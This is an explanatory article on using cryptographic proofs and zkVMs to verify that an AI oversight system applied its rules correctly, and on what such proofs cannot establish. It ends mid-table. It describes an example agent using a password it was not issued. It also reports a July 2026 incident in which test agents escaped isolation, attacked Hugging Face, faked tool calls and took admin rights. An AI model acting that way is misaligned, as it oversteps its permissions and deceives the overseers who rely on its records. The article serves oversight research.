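# Cryptographic proofs that an AI oversight system applied its rules correctly

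## What has to be proved, and to whom

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or a mailbox, often for hours without a person watching. Companies that run agents may monitor them with an oversight system, which is software that records what an agent does, judges it against written rules and reports a verdict. Whoever builds or runs the oversight system is its operator. Often only the operator sees the record, so a customer, regulator or insurer who reads the verdict has to take the operator's word for it. Cryptography can replace part of that trust with evidence that a verifier, an outsider who does not trust the operator, can check alone. The main tool is a proof that a particular program, run on particular inputs, gave a particular output. Such a proof usually removes less of the need for trust than the word "proof" suggests, and how much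 it removes depends on which program and inputs it covers.

Suppose a software company lets an agent repair a failing test in its billing code. A written rule forbids the agent from using any password it was not issued. Halfway through the session, the agent finds an administrator's password in an old configuration file, uses it to log in to the customer database, copies the customer record it needs and fixes the test. The oversight system's monitor, which reads the session log and turns it into structured findings, correctly records the observation that at step 41 the agent used a password not issued to it. The verdict rules map any such observation to "boundary violation", the most serious of three possible verdicts (the others are "clear" and "review needed"). But the oversight system's operator also sells the agent and publishes "clear" instead, because a contract renewal depends on a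 month without violations.

The customer sees one line with a session number, a date, the word "clear" and the operator's digital signature. She can tell from the signature that the operator issued this line and cannot plausibly disown it, but little else. She would see the same line after a clean session or after several kinds of misconduct. The operator might have paused the recorder for the ninety seconds that mattered, swapped the monitor for a cheaper one that misses stolen passwords, or edited the observation out by hand. It might have applied a looser set of rules, written that afternoon, or computed "boundary violation" and typed "clear". It might also have published the right verdict on Monday and replaced it on Thursday, before she looked.

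### Five claims inside one word

"The oversight was honest" therefore bundles five claims, and any one of them can be false while the other four are true.

1. Capture: the record contains every relevant event of the session.
2. Observation: the declared monitor, and nothing else, produced the observations from that record.
3. Application: the oversight system applied the rules to which the operator had committed in advance to those observations.
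4. Reporting: the operator reported the verdict that came out.
5. Retention: nobody has removed or replaced anything since.

Cryptographic proof is strongest for rule application, because that step is purely computation. The rules take in observations and return one of three verdicts, and an outsider who knows nothing about billing code can check mathematically whether the verdict follows from the observations.

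The observation claim is also about computation, at least in principle, because a monitor is a program, and a program with fixed settings and a fixed input has a definite output. But this claim is harder to prove when the monitor is itself a language model. Verdict rules may run to a few hundred lines, while a language model performs billions of arithmetic operations for each word it writes, and the proof has to cover all of them.

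Correct reporting requires that each published verdict match the computed one and that the operator publish a verdict for every session. A verifier can confirm the first by arithmetic, but she can't confirm the second without knowing how many sessions there were. Retention concerns the history of a record, and mathematics helps there only if someone outside the operator's control holds a fingerprint of the earlier version. Append-only logs build on this idea so that nobody can delete an entry undetected.

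The claim that a record captured every relevant event is a claim about the world, and no calculation over the record can reveal an event that never entered it. An operator who paused the recorder could still produce a valid proof, with every statement in it true, that the committed rules yield "clear" when applied to genuine observations from the remaining record.

### Hashes, commitments, signatures, proofs and attestations

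A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, a file that differs by one comma gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash.

A commitment is a short value, usually a hash, that fixes data now so that its owner cannot swap it later. Suppose the operator wants to fix a verdict on Monday and reveal it on Friday. On Monday it draws a long random number *r* and publishes the hash of *r* and the verdict together, H(*r*, "boundary violation"). It includes *r* because only three verdicts exist, and if it hashed the verdict alone, anyone could hash all three and compare. On Friday the operator reveals *r* and the verdict, and anyone can recompute the hash to check them. Cryptographers call the commitment hiding because nobody can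 test a guess at the verdict before Friday without *r*. They also call it binding because, to pretend on Friday that the verdict had been "clear", the operator would need another number *r′* for which H(*r′*, "clear") is the same hash, and nobody knows how to find one.

A signer uses a private key to compute a digital signature for a message, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature establishes who vouched for the message and that the message has not changed since, but not that the message is true. The signature on a false "clear" can be just as valid as the signature on a true one.

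In a proof system, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement about a computation is true. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for auditing machine-learning systems this way, writes the statement as C(*x*, *w*) = *y*. C is the computation, *x* is the public input, *y* is the public output, and *w* is a private input, called the witness, that the prover uses but does not reveal. For the billing session, C would be a program that opens the commitments and then applies the verdict rules. *x* would contain the commitments to the rules and observations, *w* would contain the rules and observations themselves and the random numbers used in the commitments, and *y* would be the verdict.

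A proof system is complete if an honest prover with a true statement always convinces the verifier. It is sound if a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing. Most practical systems are sound only on the assumption that the prover has a realistic amount of computing power. A proof system is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true.

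Soundness is the property that matters most for oversight, although people tend to call the whole field "zero-knowledge proofs". Soundness stops the operator from passing off "clear" when the committed rules and observations give "boundary violation". Zero knowledge protects the secrets of the operator or its customers but does nothing for the verifier, so a scheme with perfect zero knowledge and broken soundness would establish nothing.

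Whether secrecy matters depends on who the verifier is. A regulator who can demand the observations and the rules can rerun the rules herself, and needs little cryptography beyond a commitment showing that she received the originals. A customer or the public usually cannot have the observations, because they may quote other customers' data, and perhaps not the rules either, because publishing them would show evaders exactly where the limits are. A zero-knowledge proof can show these verifiers that the rules were applied correctly without revealing the observations or the rules. Other verifiers may see everything but don't want to repeat a long computation. They need a sound proof that is quick to check, whether or not it keeps the data secret.

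Some processors can run a program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes this area as keeping data and code intact even if someone has compromised the operating system around it. The hardware or the cloud platform signs a statement, called an attestation, that names the exact code that ran there. (RAND also uses the word more loosely, for any technical assurance about a system's properties.) A verifier who relies on an attestation is trusting the maker of the chip or the owner of the platform, rather than mathematics and the software that implements it, as she would with a proof.

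### Secret rules and paper ballots

The idea of proving that a decision-maker followed its own undisclosed rules predates AI agents. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Kroll, Huey and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, argued that publishing source code would not make automated decisions accountable. Someone selected for a tax audit can read the published selection rule and still not know whether it was used in her case. The paper set a more modest goal, procedural regularity, which means that an authority applied an announced set of rules consistently in every case.

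Their construction uses three commitments: A to the decision policy, B to the inputs of a case and C to the outcome. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that applying the policy to the inputs gives the outcome, without revealing any of the three. If the authority publishes A well before the first case, it cannot tailor the policy to the people it will judge. If every proof uses the same A, everyone faced the same policy. The application claim is almost the same, with verdict rules as the policy, observations as the inputs and a verdict as the outcome.

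Kroll and colleagues also explain why commitments alone are not enough. An authority can commit to gibberish, lose the key that opens the commitment, or refuse to hand it over. Observers will then know that it misbehaved but not how. A court might assume the worst about the missing contents, as American courts may when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence. A proof delivered with the commitment avoids this problem, because an authority that had committed to gibberish could not have produced one.

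The article's worked example is the American diversity visa lottery, which awards 50,000 residence visas a year and which some applicants suspect of favouritism. An operator who is free to choose the lottery's random numbers can generate many sets and keep the one that gives the result it likes. The article's remedy is to record a single starting value, called a seed, that comes at least partly from outside the authority, and to have the software derive all its later random choices from that seed. An operator could cheat in the same way with a monitor that is a language model, since such models usually pick their words partly at random. It could rerun the monitor on the billing session until one run missed the password, then truthfully present that run as the output of the declared monitor. So the observation claim has to cover the seed and the number of attempts as well as the model.

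The article leaves the capture problem open, in a footnote. Proving that the lottery drew fairly from the committed applications is easier than proving that those were the real applications. The authority could add entries that belong to nobody and give any visa they win to a person of its choosing. The article cites research on secure voting for ways to rule this out. It also states that procedural regularity does not make a rule a good one. Kim (2017) developed that point in a reply, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, arguing that the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code, so technical tools alone will not prevent discriminatory outcomes. Likewise, an operator whose rules never mention stolen passwords can correctly prove that the billing session was "clear" under those rules. A separate proposal, *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, applied much the same tools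 to government access to encrypted data, where the rules for access may be secret, and added protection against back-dated records.

The other half of the idea comes from voting research. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, used the term "software-independent" for a voting system in which a bug or alteration that nobody has noticed in the software can never change who wins without leaving some way to find out. (Rivest (2008) is the journal version, under the same title.) The software may be faulty or even malicious, as long as someone can detect the damage. A machine that scans paper ballots meets this definition because officials can recount the paper by hand, while a paperless machine does not.

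The standard carries over to oversight with little change. An unnoticed fault in the oversight system should not be able to cause an undetectable wrong verdict. A sound proof comes close to meeting this standard for rule application, because the verifier can check the result without trusting the operator's code, though she does have to trust the code that checks the proof. The analogy with voting fails for capture. A paper ballot works because the voter looked at it before it went into the box, so there is a second record that the machine did not write. An agent's session has no voter to check the record, so there is nothing to compare it against unless something outside the operator's control recorded the same events independently.

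### July 2026

In one recent case such an account existed, more or less by luck, because the victim had its own evidence. In July 2026 agents under test at OpenAI got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion in its own security data and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates its detection of suspicious activity to 19 July and the link to Hugging Face to 20 July. Hugging Face later reconstructed some 17,600 actions from logs the agent had left on a code sandbox it used, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

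Outsiders depended on OpenAI for information about what happened inside the company. The main outside review is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group that also posted the report (Redwood Research, 2026). The reviewers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and found that roughly 1,200 agents had traded messages on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They worked from a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, all supplied by OpenAI. They could request more data, and received it, but could not access OpenAI's systems directly or query the model that did most of the damage. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation needs, among other things, the ability to run every model involved.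 OpenAI also set the dates under review and could redact non-public information, although METR states that, except where the report notes it, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions. OpenAI "attested" that the transcripts were unredacted, which here means the company gave its word without a hardware-generated signature.

None of this suggests that OpenAI misled anyone, and METR praises its openness. To check how complete the transcripts were, the reviewers drew 100 messages at random from the message board, looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one, and estimated that they held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This was a sensible check, but it compared one OpenAI record with another. The agents, like OpenAI, also had a motive to falsify records. Over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked, in small experiments,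 by running one command while appearing to run another. By 19 July agents had administrator rights on the cluster that hosted the board, and OpenAI made its copy of the board on the 20th. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any way that mattered, but says it cannot rule this out.

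## How a proof of correct rule application works

Before an operator can prove that it applied its rules correctly, it has to state the claim so exactly that a machine can check it. In the billing case the customer has three public values: a commitment *K*₁ to the observations, a commitment *K*₂ to the rules, and the verdict *v*. The operator claims to know observations *x*, rules *R* and random numbers *r*₁ and *r*₂ for which

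H(*r*₁, *x*) = *K*₁,  H(*r*₂, *R*) = *K*₂  and  *R*(*x*) = *v*.

In words, the operator committed to exactly these observations and these rules, and the rules applied to the observations give the published verdict.

The operator has to prove that it knows such an *x*, not just that one exists. There are far more possible lists of observations than the 2²⁵⁶ possible SHA-256 outputs, so many lists share any given hash, and some of them would result in a "clear". The operator could therefore prove that such a list exists for almost any session, including this one. But nobody can find two lists with the same hash, so an operator that knows a list behind *K*₁ knows only the one it committed to. Cryptographers call a proof with this stronger guarantee an argument of knowledge.

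The statement must also include a session number, or the operator could attach the proof from one clean session to every later one. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) defines a similar relation for authorizing actions. The public part of that relation contains commitments to the requested action and its context, a policy identifier, and "freshness parameters" to prevent the reuse of old proofs.

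### A rule small enough to check by hand

Suppose the verdict is "boundary violation" if any concern in a forbidden category has a severity of 3 or more on a scale from 0 to 5. Otherwise, the verdict is "review needed" if the weights of all the concerns add up to 5 or more, and "clear" if they add up to less. The monitor raised three concerns in the billing session.

| Step | Concern | Forbidden *f* | Severity *s* | Severe *h* | Violation *b* | Any so far *a* | Weight *w* | Total *W* |
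|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Edited a file outside the task's folder | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 41 | Used a password not issued to it | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 43 | Copied a customer record | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The monitor supplied the severities and weights, and the rules list the forbidden categories. The program that applies the rules computed the remaining columns, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The total weight is only 4, so the verdict depends entirely on the middle row.

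Proof systems work with equations, called constraints, and each step of the rule has to become one. With a dash for the value in the row above (0 before the first row), they are:

- *h*(*h* − 1) = 0, so *h* is either 0 or 1.
- *d*(*d* − 1)(*d* − 2) = 0, where *d* = *h*(*s* − 3) + (1 − *h*)(2 − *s*). This holds only if *h* is 1 for severities of 3 or more and 0 for the rest.
- *b* − *fh* = 0, so a row is a violation if it is both forbidden and severe.
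- *a* − *a′* − *b* + *a′b* = 0, so *a* turns to 1 at the first violation and stays there.
- *W* − *W′* − *w* = 0, which keeps the running total.
- *v* − 2*a* − (1 − *a*)*g* = 0 in the last row, where *v* is 0 for "clear", 1 for "review needed" and 2 for "boundary violation", and *g* is 1 if the total weight is 5 or more. (A constraint like the one for *h* fixes *g*.)

If the operator claims "clear" by setting *v* to 0, the last constraint comes to −2 instead of 0. Changing the final *a* to 0 fixes this but breaks the constraint on *a* in the third row. If the operator also changes the second row's *a*, the constraint fails in that row, where *b* = 1. Changing *b* to 0 breaks *b* − *fh* = 0. Changing *h* to 0 makes *d* equal to −2, which fails because (−2)(−3)(−4) is −24 instead of 0. The operator can then change only the data, but lowering the severity from 4 to 2 means the observations no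 longer match *K*₁, and taking password use off the forbidden list means the rules no longer match *K*₂.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) gives another, more general way to turn rules into arithmetic, in which 0 stands for true and any positive number for false. An equality becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. "Clear" requires every row to have *f* = 0 or *h* = 0, and the total weight to be below 5. Each row contributes *f*²*h*², which gives 0, 1 and 0, and the weight check adds 0. The sum is 1, so "clear" is false. Gabbay proposes that agents attach a proof of this kind to an action before carrying it out.

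### From program to execution trace

Writing such equations by hand for a few hundred lines of rules would be tedious. A zkVM makes this unnecessary. It is a virtual machine that runs an ordinary program and outputs a proof that the program ran correctly. The company Mnemom already offers a product that proves a monitor's verdicts. The best-documented zkVM is probably RISC Zero's, which is open source. *RISC Zero zkVM* (Bruestle and Gafni, 2023) describes it in enough detail to follow the method from start to finish.

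The operator writes a program that reads *x*, *R* and the two random numbers as private inputs, hashes them, applies the rules, and writes *K*₁, *K*₂, the session number and the verdict to a public output. A compiler turns the program into machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design. The zkVM loads this code into its memory and hashes the memory's initial contents, before any instruction runs, to produce the image ID, which identifies the program. According to RISC Zero's *FAQ*, this hash leaves out parts of the file that do not affect what the program does, such as timestamps.

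As the program runs, the zkVM records its complete state at every clock cycle. This record, called the execution trace, is a table like the one above but far longer, with a row for each cycle and columns for the processor's registers and memory operations. The memory columns appear twice, once in order of time and once sorted by address and then by time. In the sorted copy, each read comes right after the previous operation on the same address, so a constraint between neighbouring rows can check that the read returned the stored value. A separate randomized check confirms that both copies contain the same entries.

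The constraints now describe the processor instead of the verdict rule. RISC Zero's processor has thousands of constraints, each a polynomial that equals 0 on a valid trace. These constraints are the same for every program; only the code in memory differs, and the image ID fixes that code.

The operator commits to the trace and answers a few questions about it. Sending the customer the whole trace would reveal the observations and the rules, and checking every row would take her longer than rerunning the program. To commit, the operator treats each column as a list of points and finds the polynomial that passes through them. It then evaluates the polynomial at several times as many points as the column has rows, and puts the values in a Merkle tree, which hashes values in pairs, then hashes the hashes in pairs, until one hash is left, the root. The root commits the operator to the whole table.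 The operator can later reveal any single value, with a short chain of hashes to show that the value is in the tree.

The extra points make cheating easier to detect because two different polynomials of low degree can agree at only a few points. If the table has four times as many points as the column has rows, a single false cell in the trace changes at least three quarters of the table.

### Why a random question is enough

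The constraint *b* − *fh* = 0 shows the principle on a small scale. Number the three rows of the toy table 1, 2 and 3. The polynomial through the *f* column is *f*(*X*) = −(*X* − 1)(*X* − 3), and the one through the *h* column is *h*(*X*) = (*X* − 1)(4 − *X*)/2. In the honest table the *b* column equals the *f* column. Then

*C*(*X*) = *b*(*X*) − *f*(*X*)*h*(*X*) = −(*X* − 1)(*X* − 2)(*X* − 3)²/2.

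This polynomial is 0 at all three rows, as required, so *Z*(*X*) = (*X* − 1)(*X* − 2)(*X* − 3) divides it. The quotient is *V*(*X*) = (3 − *X*)/2.

If the operator falsely sets *b* to 0 in the second row, *C*(2) is −1. *Z* then no longer divides *C*, so no polynomial *V* satisfies *VZ* = *C*. The operator still has to commit to some *V* before the customer picks a number *z* and checks whether *V*(*z*)*Z*(*z*) = *C*(*z*). Suppose the operator commits to the *V* from the correct table and the customer picks 10. The left side is −3.5 × 504 = −1,764. The right side would also be −1,764 for the correct table, but it is −1,701 for the false one, so the check fails.

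A dishonest operator could still pass the check if the customer happened to pick a *z* at which the two sides are equal. When the table is false, the difference between the two sides is a nonzero polynomial of some degree *d*, which has at most *d* roots. If the customer picks *z* at random from a set *F* containing |*F*| numbers, she hits a root with a probability of at most *d*/|*F*|. In the toy case the two sides differ by −(*X* − 1)(*X* − 3), so *d* is 2 and the false table would have passed only if she had picked 1 or 3. *F* has to be a field, a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. zkVMs use finite fields, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime.

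In RISC Zero's design the prime is 2³¹ − 2²⁷ + 1, about two billion. With *d* = 2²⁰, roughly a million, a false trace would pass about once in 1,920 attempts, which is far too often. So the zkVM draws *z* from a larger field in which each element consists of four numbers modulo that prime. That field has nearly 2¹²⁴ elements, and the bound falls to about 2²⁰/2¹²⁴ = 2⁻¹⁰⁴, or one chance in 2 × 10³¹. One such check can cover thousands of constraints, because the verifier first picks a random number α and the prover adds the constraint polynomials together, multiplying the second by α, the third by α², and so on. RISC Zero's *Proof System Sequence Diagram and Spec* lists these steps in order.

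The figure of 2⁻¹⁰⁴ bounds the chance of error in only one check. Bruestle and Gafni add up four sources of error, the most delicate of which is the test that the committed tables come from low-degree polynomials. Without this test, a cheating operator could fill a table with the values of *C*(*X*)/*Z*(*X*) point by point, and the table would satisfy the equation everywhere but would not come from a low-degree polynomial. The test, called FRI, repeatedly splits a table, mixes the pieces into a smaller one, and compares the tables at 50 random places. For tables four times as long as the trace, their formula puts the chance that the 50 comparisons miss a bad table at about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ if a mathematical conjecture holds, and at about 2⁻⁵⁰ based only on what the paper treats as proven.

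RISC Zero's *Cryptographic Security Model* accordingly rates the whole prover for RISC-V programs at 96 bits of security, less than 2⁻¹⁰⁴ would imply. A forger would need around 2⁹⁶ attempts, which the company estimates would take 100,000 years on a million high-end graphics cards. The rating assumes that the hash function behaves like a random one and that the best known attack on this type of proof is the best possible. It doesn't cover software bugs, and a single missing constraint could let a false trace pass every time.

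### Replacing the verifier with a hash function

So far the customer has picked α and *z* herself. She would therefore have to be online whenever the operator makes a proof, and the proof would convince nobody else, since an outsider could not rule out that she and the operator had agreed on the questions beforehand. The standard solution, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in the 1980s, is for the prover to hash everything it has sent so far and use the result as the next question.

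In RISC Zero's zkVM, the prover commits to the trace and hashes the Merkle roots to obtain the challenge α. It then uses α to compute *V*, commits to *V*, and hashes again to obtain the challenge *z*. If it changes one cell of the trace, the root changes and so does every later challenge. It also can't choose *V* to suit *z*, because *z* depends on the commitment to *V*. Anyone can redo the hashing later and confirm that the prover answered the right challenges.

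The prover can still retry in private as often as it likes, so a proof that let each cheating attempt succeed with a chance of one in 1,920 would be useless. Designers therefore measure security by the number of attempts a prover would need to cheat successfully.

The hash also has to cover the whole statement, including public values such as the verdict. If an operator left the verdict out, it might be able to change the verdict after learning the questions. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) built a gateway that lets one agent prove facts to another, such as that an order is below a client's limit, without revealing the amount. The gateway issues a fresh number for each request, and the prover hashes it with the action, the rule's version and both agents' identities. In his tests, proofs reused for a different request or action failed.

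The result is a receipt, which consists of the public output, called the journal, and the proof, called the seal. For the billing session, the journal would hold *K*₁, *K*₂, the session number and "boundary violation". Verification fails if someone changes the verdict in the journal, runs a different program or tampers with the execution. Bruestle and Gafni say checking a receipt takes milliseconds.

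The Ethereum Foundation's *Towards a zkVM architecture whitepaper* (2026) describes how current zkVMs handle long programs. They split a trace of up to a billion instructions into segments and prove each one separately. They then prove that they have verified those proofs, combining them in a tree until a single proof remains. The foundation has asked zkVM teams for written arguments that their whole construction is sound, due in December 2026.

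To keep the inputs secret, the prover adds random padding to the columns and evaluates the polynomials only at points outside the rows of the trace, so it never reveals an actual cell. However, RISC Zero warns that it has not written out a mathematical proof that its system is zero-knowledge. Proofs from its first stage also reveal how long the execution was, which in an oversight system might give a clue to how many concerns the monitor raised. Whoever generates the proof sees the private inputs, so an operator that rents a proving service reveals its rules and observations to that service.

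### What the customer needs besides the receipt

A customer can conclude little from a valid receipt alone. She also needs the program's source code and a way to compile it into exactly the same machine code, so that she can check which program the image ID identifies. The operator could write a program that copies *K*₁, *K*₂ and the word "clear" to the journal without applying the rules, and the receipt would still verify against that program's image ID. In RISC Zero's *Receipts 101*, the verifier therefore either computes the image ID herself or gets it through a channel she trusts.

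Compiling the same source with a different version of the compiler can produce different machine code and so a different image ID. RISC Zero's build tool avoids this by running the compiler inside a container, a packaged software environment that is the same on every computer. Axiom's *Reproducible Build*, written for a different zkVM called OpenVM, also uses a container and names the exact compiler versions to use. Somebody also has to read the source, because a line that returns "clear" for all sessions of one favoured agent would compile, run and be proved like any other. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) suggests checking proofs against a register of audited code hashes. Customers would then not have to read the source themselves, but they would have to trust the auditor.

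The customer or another outsider must also receive the rule commitment *K*₂ before the session, because a hash does not show when it was made. If the operator first publishes *K*₂ with the verdict, the operator can remove password use from the forbidden list after the session, commit to the shortened list, and prove "clear" without making a false statement. Gopalakrishna has a governance team sign every rule, because a compromised agent that could define its own check would register a limit too high to constrain it and then comply with it. The signature protects the rules against the agents, but it would protect a customer against the operator only if the signer did not answer to the operator.

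Finally, *K*₁ has to come from a source she trusts. Suppose the operator deletes the middle row of the table before committing to the observations. The remaining rows contain no violation and their weights add up to 2, so every constraint holds for "clear". The proof is valid even though the agent used the password. As Gopalakrishna puts it, a proof binds a statement to the committed value, never to the system of record. He prefers to run the prover beside the original data and have the data's source sign the commitment. In an oversight system that source is the monitor, which usually belongs to the operator, so the operator would in effect be signing its own data. The operator could instead use the same method to prove that the declared monitor produced the observations, but this takes far more computation if the monitor is a language model.

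### When the customer may not read the rules

All of this is harder if the rules are secret. *ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026), a draft standard from July, addresses that case for Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs called smart contracts. It is modelled on fraud screening for corporate expense cards, where the card network applies rules that neither cardholders nor merchants are allowed to see. Under the draft, an agent's action goes ahead only after a smart contract called the guard has checked a proof that the secret rules allow it.

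The company that keeps the rules registers a hash of each version. It then proves that it ran a fixed interpreter, which takes the rules as private input, checks that they match a registered hash, and applies them to the action to compute the decision. The draft forbids the interpreter from accepting the decision as an input, because the company could otherwise supply "allow" and prove only that it had done so.

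Fatonie and colleagues say the design depends on using a fixed interpreter. If the company compiled its rules into the program, every rule change would alter the program's identifier, and a company that revises its rules weekly would have to replace the verifier on every blockchain it uses. Because the interpreter reads the rules as data, a rule change alters only the registered hash. Each proof takes more computation, however, because the interpreter must be able to handle any policy. A fixed interpreter would also suit an oversight system's customer, who could have the interpreter audited once and would then see every rule change as a new commitment and every program change as a new identifier.

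The draft distinguishes three kinds of refusal: a rule prohibited the action, no rule permitted it, or the program could not evaluate the rules. An oversight system would benefit from including the third kind, so that a failed evaluation cannot produce a "clear" result.

The registered hash is normally computed without a random value, so that an auditor who later receives the rules can check them against it directly. Such a hash hides the rules only if nobody can guess them, and the toy rule, with its two small thresholds and a list of categories, would be easy to guess. For rules this simple, the draft requires the company to add a long random value before hashing and to give that value to the auditor along with the rules.

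*ERC-8354* is still a proposal. Its reference implementation includes a working interpreter, but the published tests of the guard contract use a stand-in for the proof verifier, so they test how the contract handles verdicts, not the cryptography.

A valid proof shows a customer who cannot read the rules that the operator applied some set of rules, that the set matches a particular commitment, and that it gave this verdict. If she has held the commitment since before the session, she also knows that the operator did not write the rules to fit the case. She still doesn't know whether the rules forbid anything. Fatonie and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own scheme, where a company that commits to "always allow" produces proofs that verify. Proofs also verify when the interpreter misapplies every rule in the same way. *ERC-8366* (2026), a related proposal on spending limits, describes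 its prover as a trusted policy engine. In an oversight system, the prover is the operator, whom the customer has no reason to trust.

She could learn a little more by asking for test cases. If she made up a list of observations that included a stolen password, the operator could prove what verdict the committed rules give it, which would reveal that much about the rules. But the rules could be written to recognize such tests and treat them differently, so a reliable answer requires someone to read the rules in full. Fatonie and colleagues advise companies to state in advance who can compel disclosure and how quickly, and would treat a company that discloses its rules to nobody as "an unaccountable oracle with extra steps". The auditor also needs the version of the rules that was in force on the day. The draft therefore forbids overwriting old entries in the registry. If they were overwritten,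 old proofs would still verify, but the auditor could no longer tell which rules they were about.

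## What theory says such proofs cannot establish

An operator that deletes the row for step 41 before committing to the observations can still prove a "clear" result, and no improvement in proof systems will prevent this. Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, and their argument applies to any evidence drawn only from the operator's own records. Other theoretical results limit what can be proved about rules that depend on somebody's judgement and about monitors with a hidden flaw. All of these results rest on assumptions, and most ways around them require someone other than the operator to help produce the evidence.

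### Events that left no record

Zhao and colleagues imagine an auditor who has to decide whether a claim about an agent, such as "every email the agent sent had a valid permission", is true. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may sign it. This party can omit actions from the log but never invents them. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter those records. The auditor can find the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. Her decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

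Suppose the agent sent two emails, *a* and *b*, both with permission, and its log lists both. The claim is true. If the agent also sent a third email, *c*, without permission and left it out of the log, the claim is false, but the log is the same. A rule whose only input is this log must therefore return the same finding in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent *c*, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

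For any history in which the claim is true, one can imagine another with one extra violation that the audited party kept out of its log. If the independent records would be the same in both, a sound rule can never return "supported", no matter how many clean entries the log contains.

Protecting the log doesn't help either. A signature authenticates the entries that the audited party handed over. In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash of the one before, so an outsider who holds an earlier checkpoint can detect later edits. But email *c* was never an entry. The signed log and the checkpoint are the same whether or not the agent sent it, and both verify. (An experiment called Hearsay, which Zhao and colleagues cite, found this in practice with logs that agent software kept about itself.)

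The paper does not discuss zero-knowledge proofs, but its argument also applies to them. The operator computes a receipt from the committed observations, so the receipt verifies even if the agent also did something the recorder missed.

Showing that a claim is false is easier than showing that it is true. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with invented teaching records about a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. Under the firm's written policy, each external email with an attachment needs a permission that is approved in advance and issued by the firm's authorization server. On 6 March, the agent emails a document to a press address after someone confirms the action in its chat window. The mail gateway logs the delivery, but the server's log contains no permission for it. This one email contradicts the claim for the whole month, even if half the other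 records are missing, whereas a thousand emails with permissions would not establish it.

Even this finding depends on the server's log being complete for the relevant period, because the violation is the absence of a permission. For another email in the same case, a storage migration destroyed the log for the hour in question, so the right finding is "undecidable". The billing session raises the same problem, because the rule forbids the agent from using passwords that nobody issued to it. A login record would show that the agent used the administrator's password, but to show that this broke the rule, the customer would also need a complete list of the passwords issued to the agent.

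The negative result depends little on the assumption that the audited party never invents entries. If the party could invent them, even more histories would fit the same records, and claims would be harder to support. The assumption matters more for contradictions, which may rest on the audited party's own entry. It is unsafe, because OpenAI's transcripts contain faked tool calls.

Independence is a bigger problem. In the email case, other teams at the same firm run the gateway and the authorization server. This may be enough for a firm checking its own agent, but not for a customer who suspects the firm. The customer needs an independent recorder, a component outside the operator's control that separately records the same events. If the software company in the billing case runs the customer database itself, the database's login records might serve this purpose.

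Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend sending important actions through a component that the agent doesn't control, and comparing its records with the agent's log in both directions. Permissions also need a record that the agent doesn't control. If only the agent's software recorded that a person approved an action, an auditor using a sound rule cannot confirm the approval, because the log could look the same if nobody had approved it. These conditions are necessary but don't guarantee that the auditor can support a claim. For example, a gateway that records every email it carries will miss any that the agent sends another way.

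### Rules that ask for someone's judgement

The toy verdict rule was pure arithmetic on recorded observations, but many useful rules are not. For example, a rule might forbid the agent from copying more of a customer's record than the repair requires. A program can count the fields the agent copied, but someone, such as a privacy officer, has to judge how many it needed. Theorists call such an outside source of answers an oracle. A computation can send an oracle questions and use its answers, but cannot inspect how it produces them. An oracle can be a person, a laboratory test or a database.

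*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) considers claims that there is a secret *w* for which *D*ᶠ(*x*, *w*) = 1, where *D* is the computation, *f* is the oracle it consults and *x* is public. In the privacy example, *w* would be the observations, *x* the commitments and the verdict, and *f* the officer's judgement. Both the operator and the customer may query *f*. The paper shows that an operator cannot always convince a customer of such a claim without revealing *w*, even if both are allowed far more time for the proof than the computation takes.

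The proof uses an oracle whose answers are random bits, drawn once and then fixed. These bits fill a table with 2^*m* rows, each labeled with *m* bits, and *m* columns. A question names a row and a column, and the answer is the bit at that position. The claim is that some row contains only zeros, and the secret is that row's label. Someone who knows the label can check the claim with *m* questions. Anyone else has almost no chance of finding such a row when *m* is large, because each row is all zeros with a probability of only 2^−*m*. With *m* = 100, the chance of finding one by reading a trillion rows is less than 1 in 10¹⁸.

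The paper compares the table to a search for drugs. Each row is a molecule, each column is a laboratory test, and a zero means the molecule passed. The claim is that some molecule passes every test. To have a test repeated, a customer must tell the laboratory which molecule to use, but the molecule's structure is the trade secret.

With *m* = 3 the table is small enough to print.

| Row label | Real answers | Answers the cheating operator uses |
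|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 001 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 010 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
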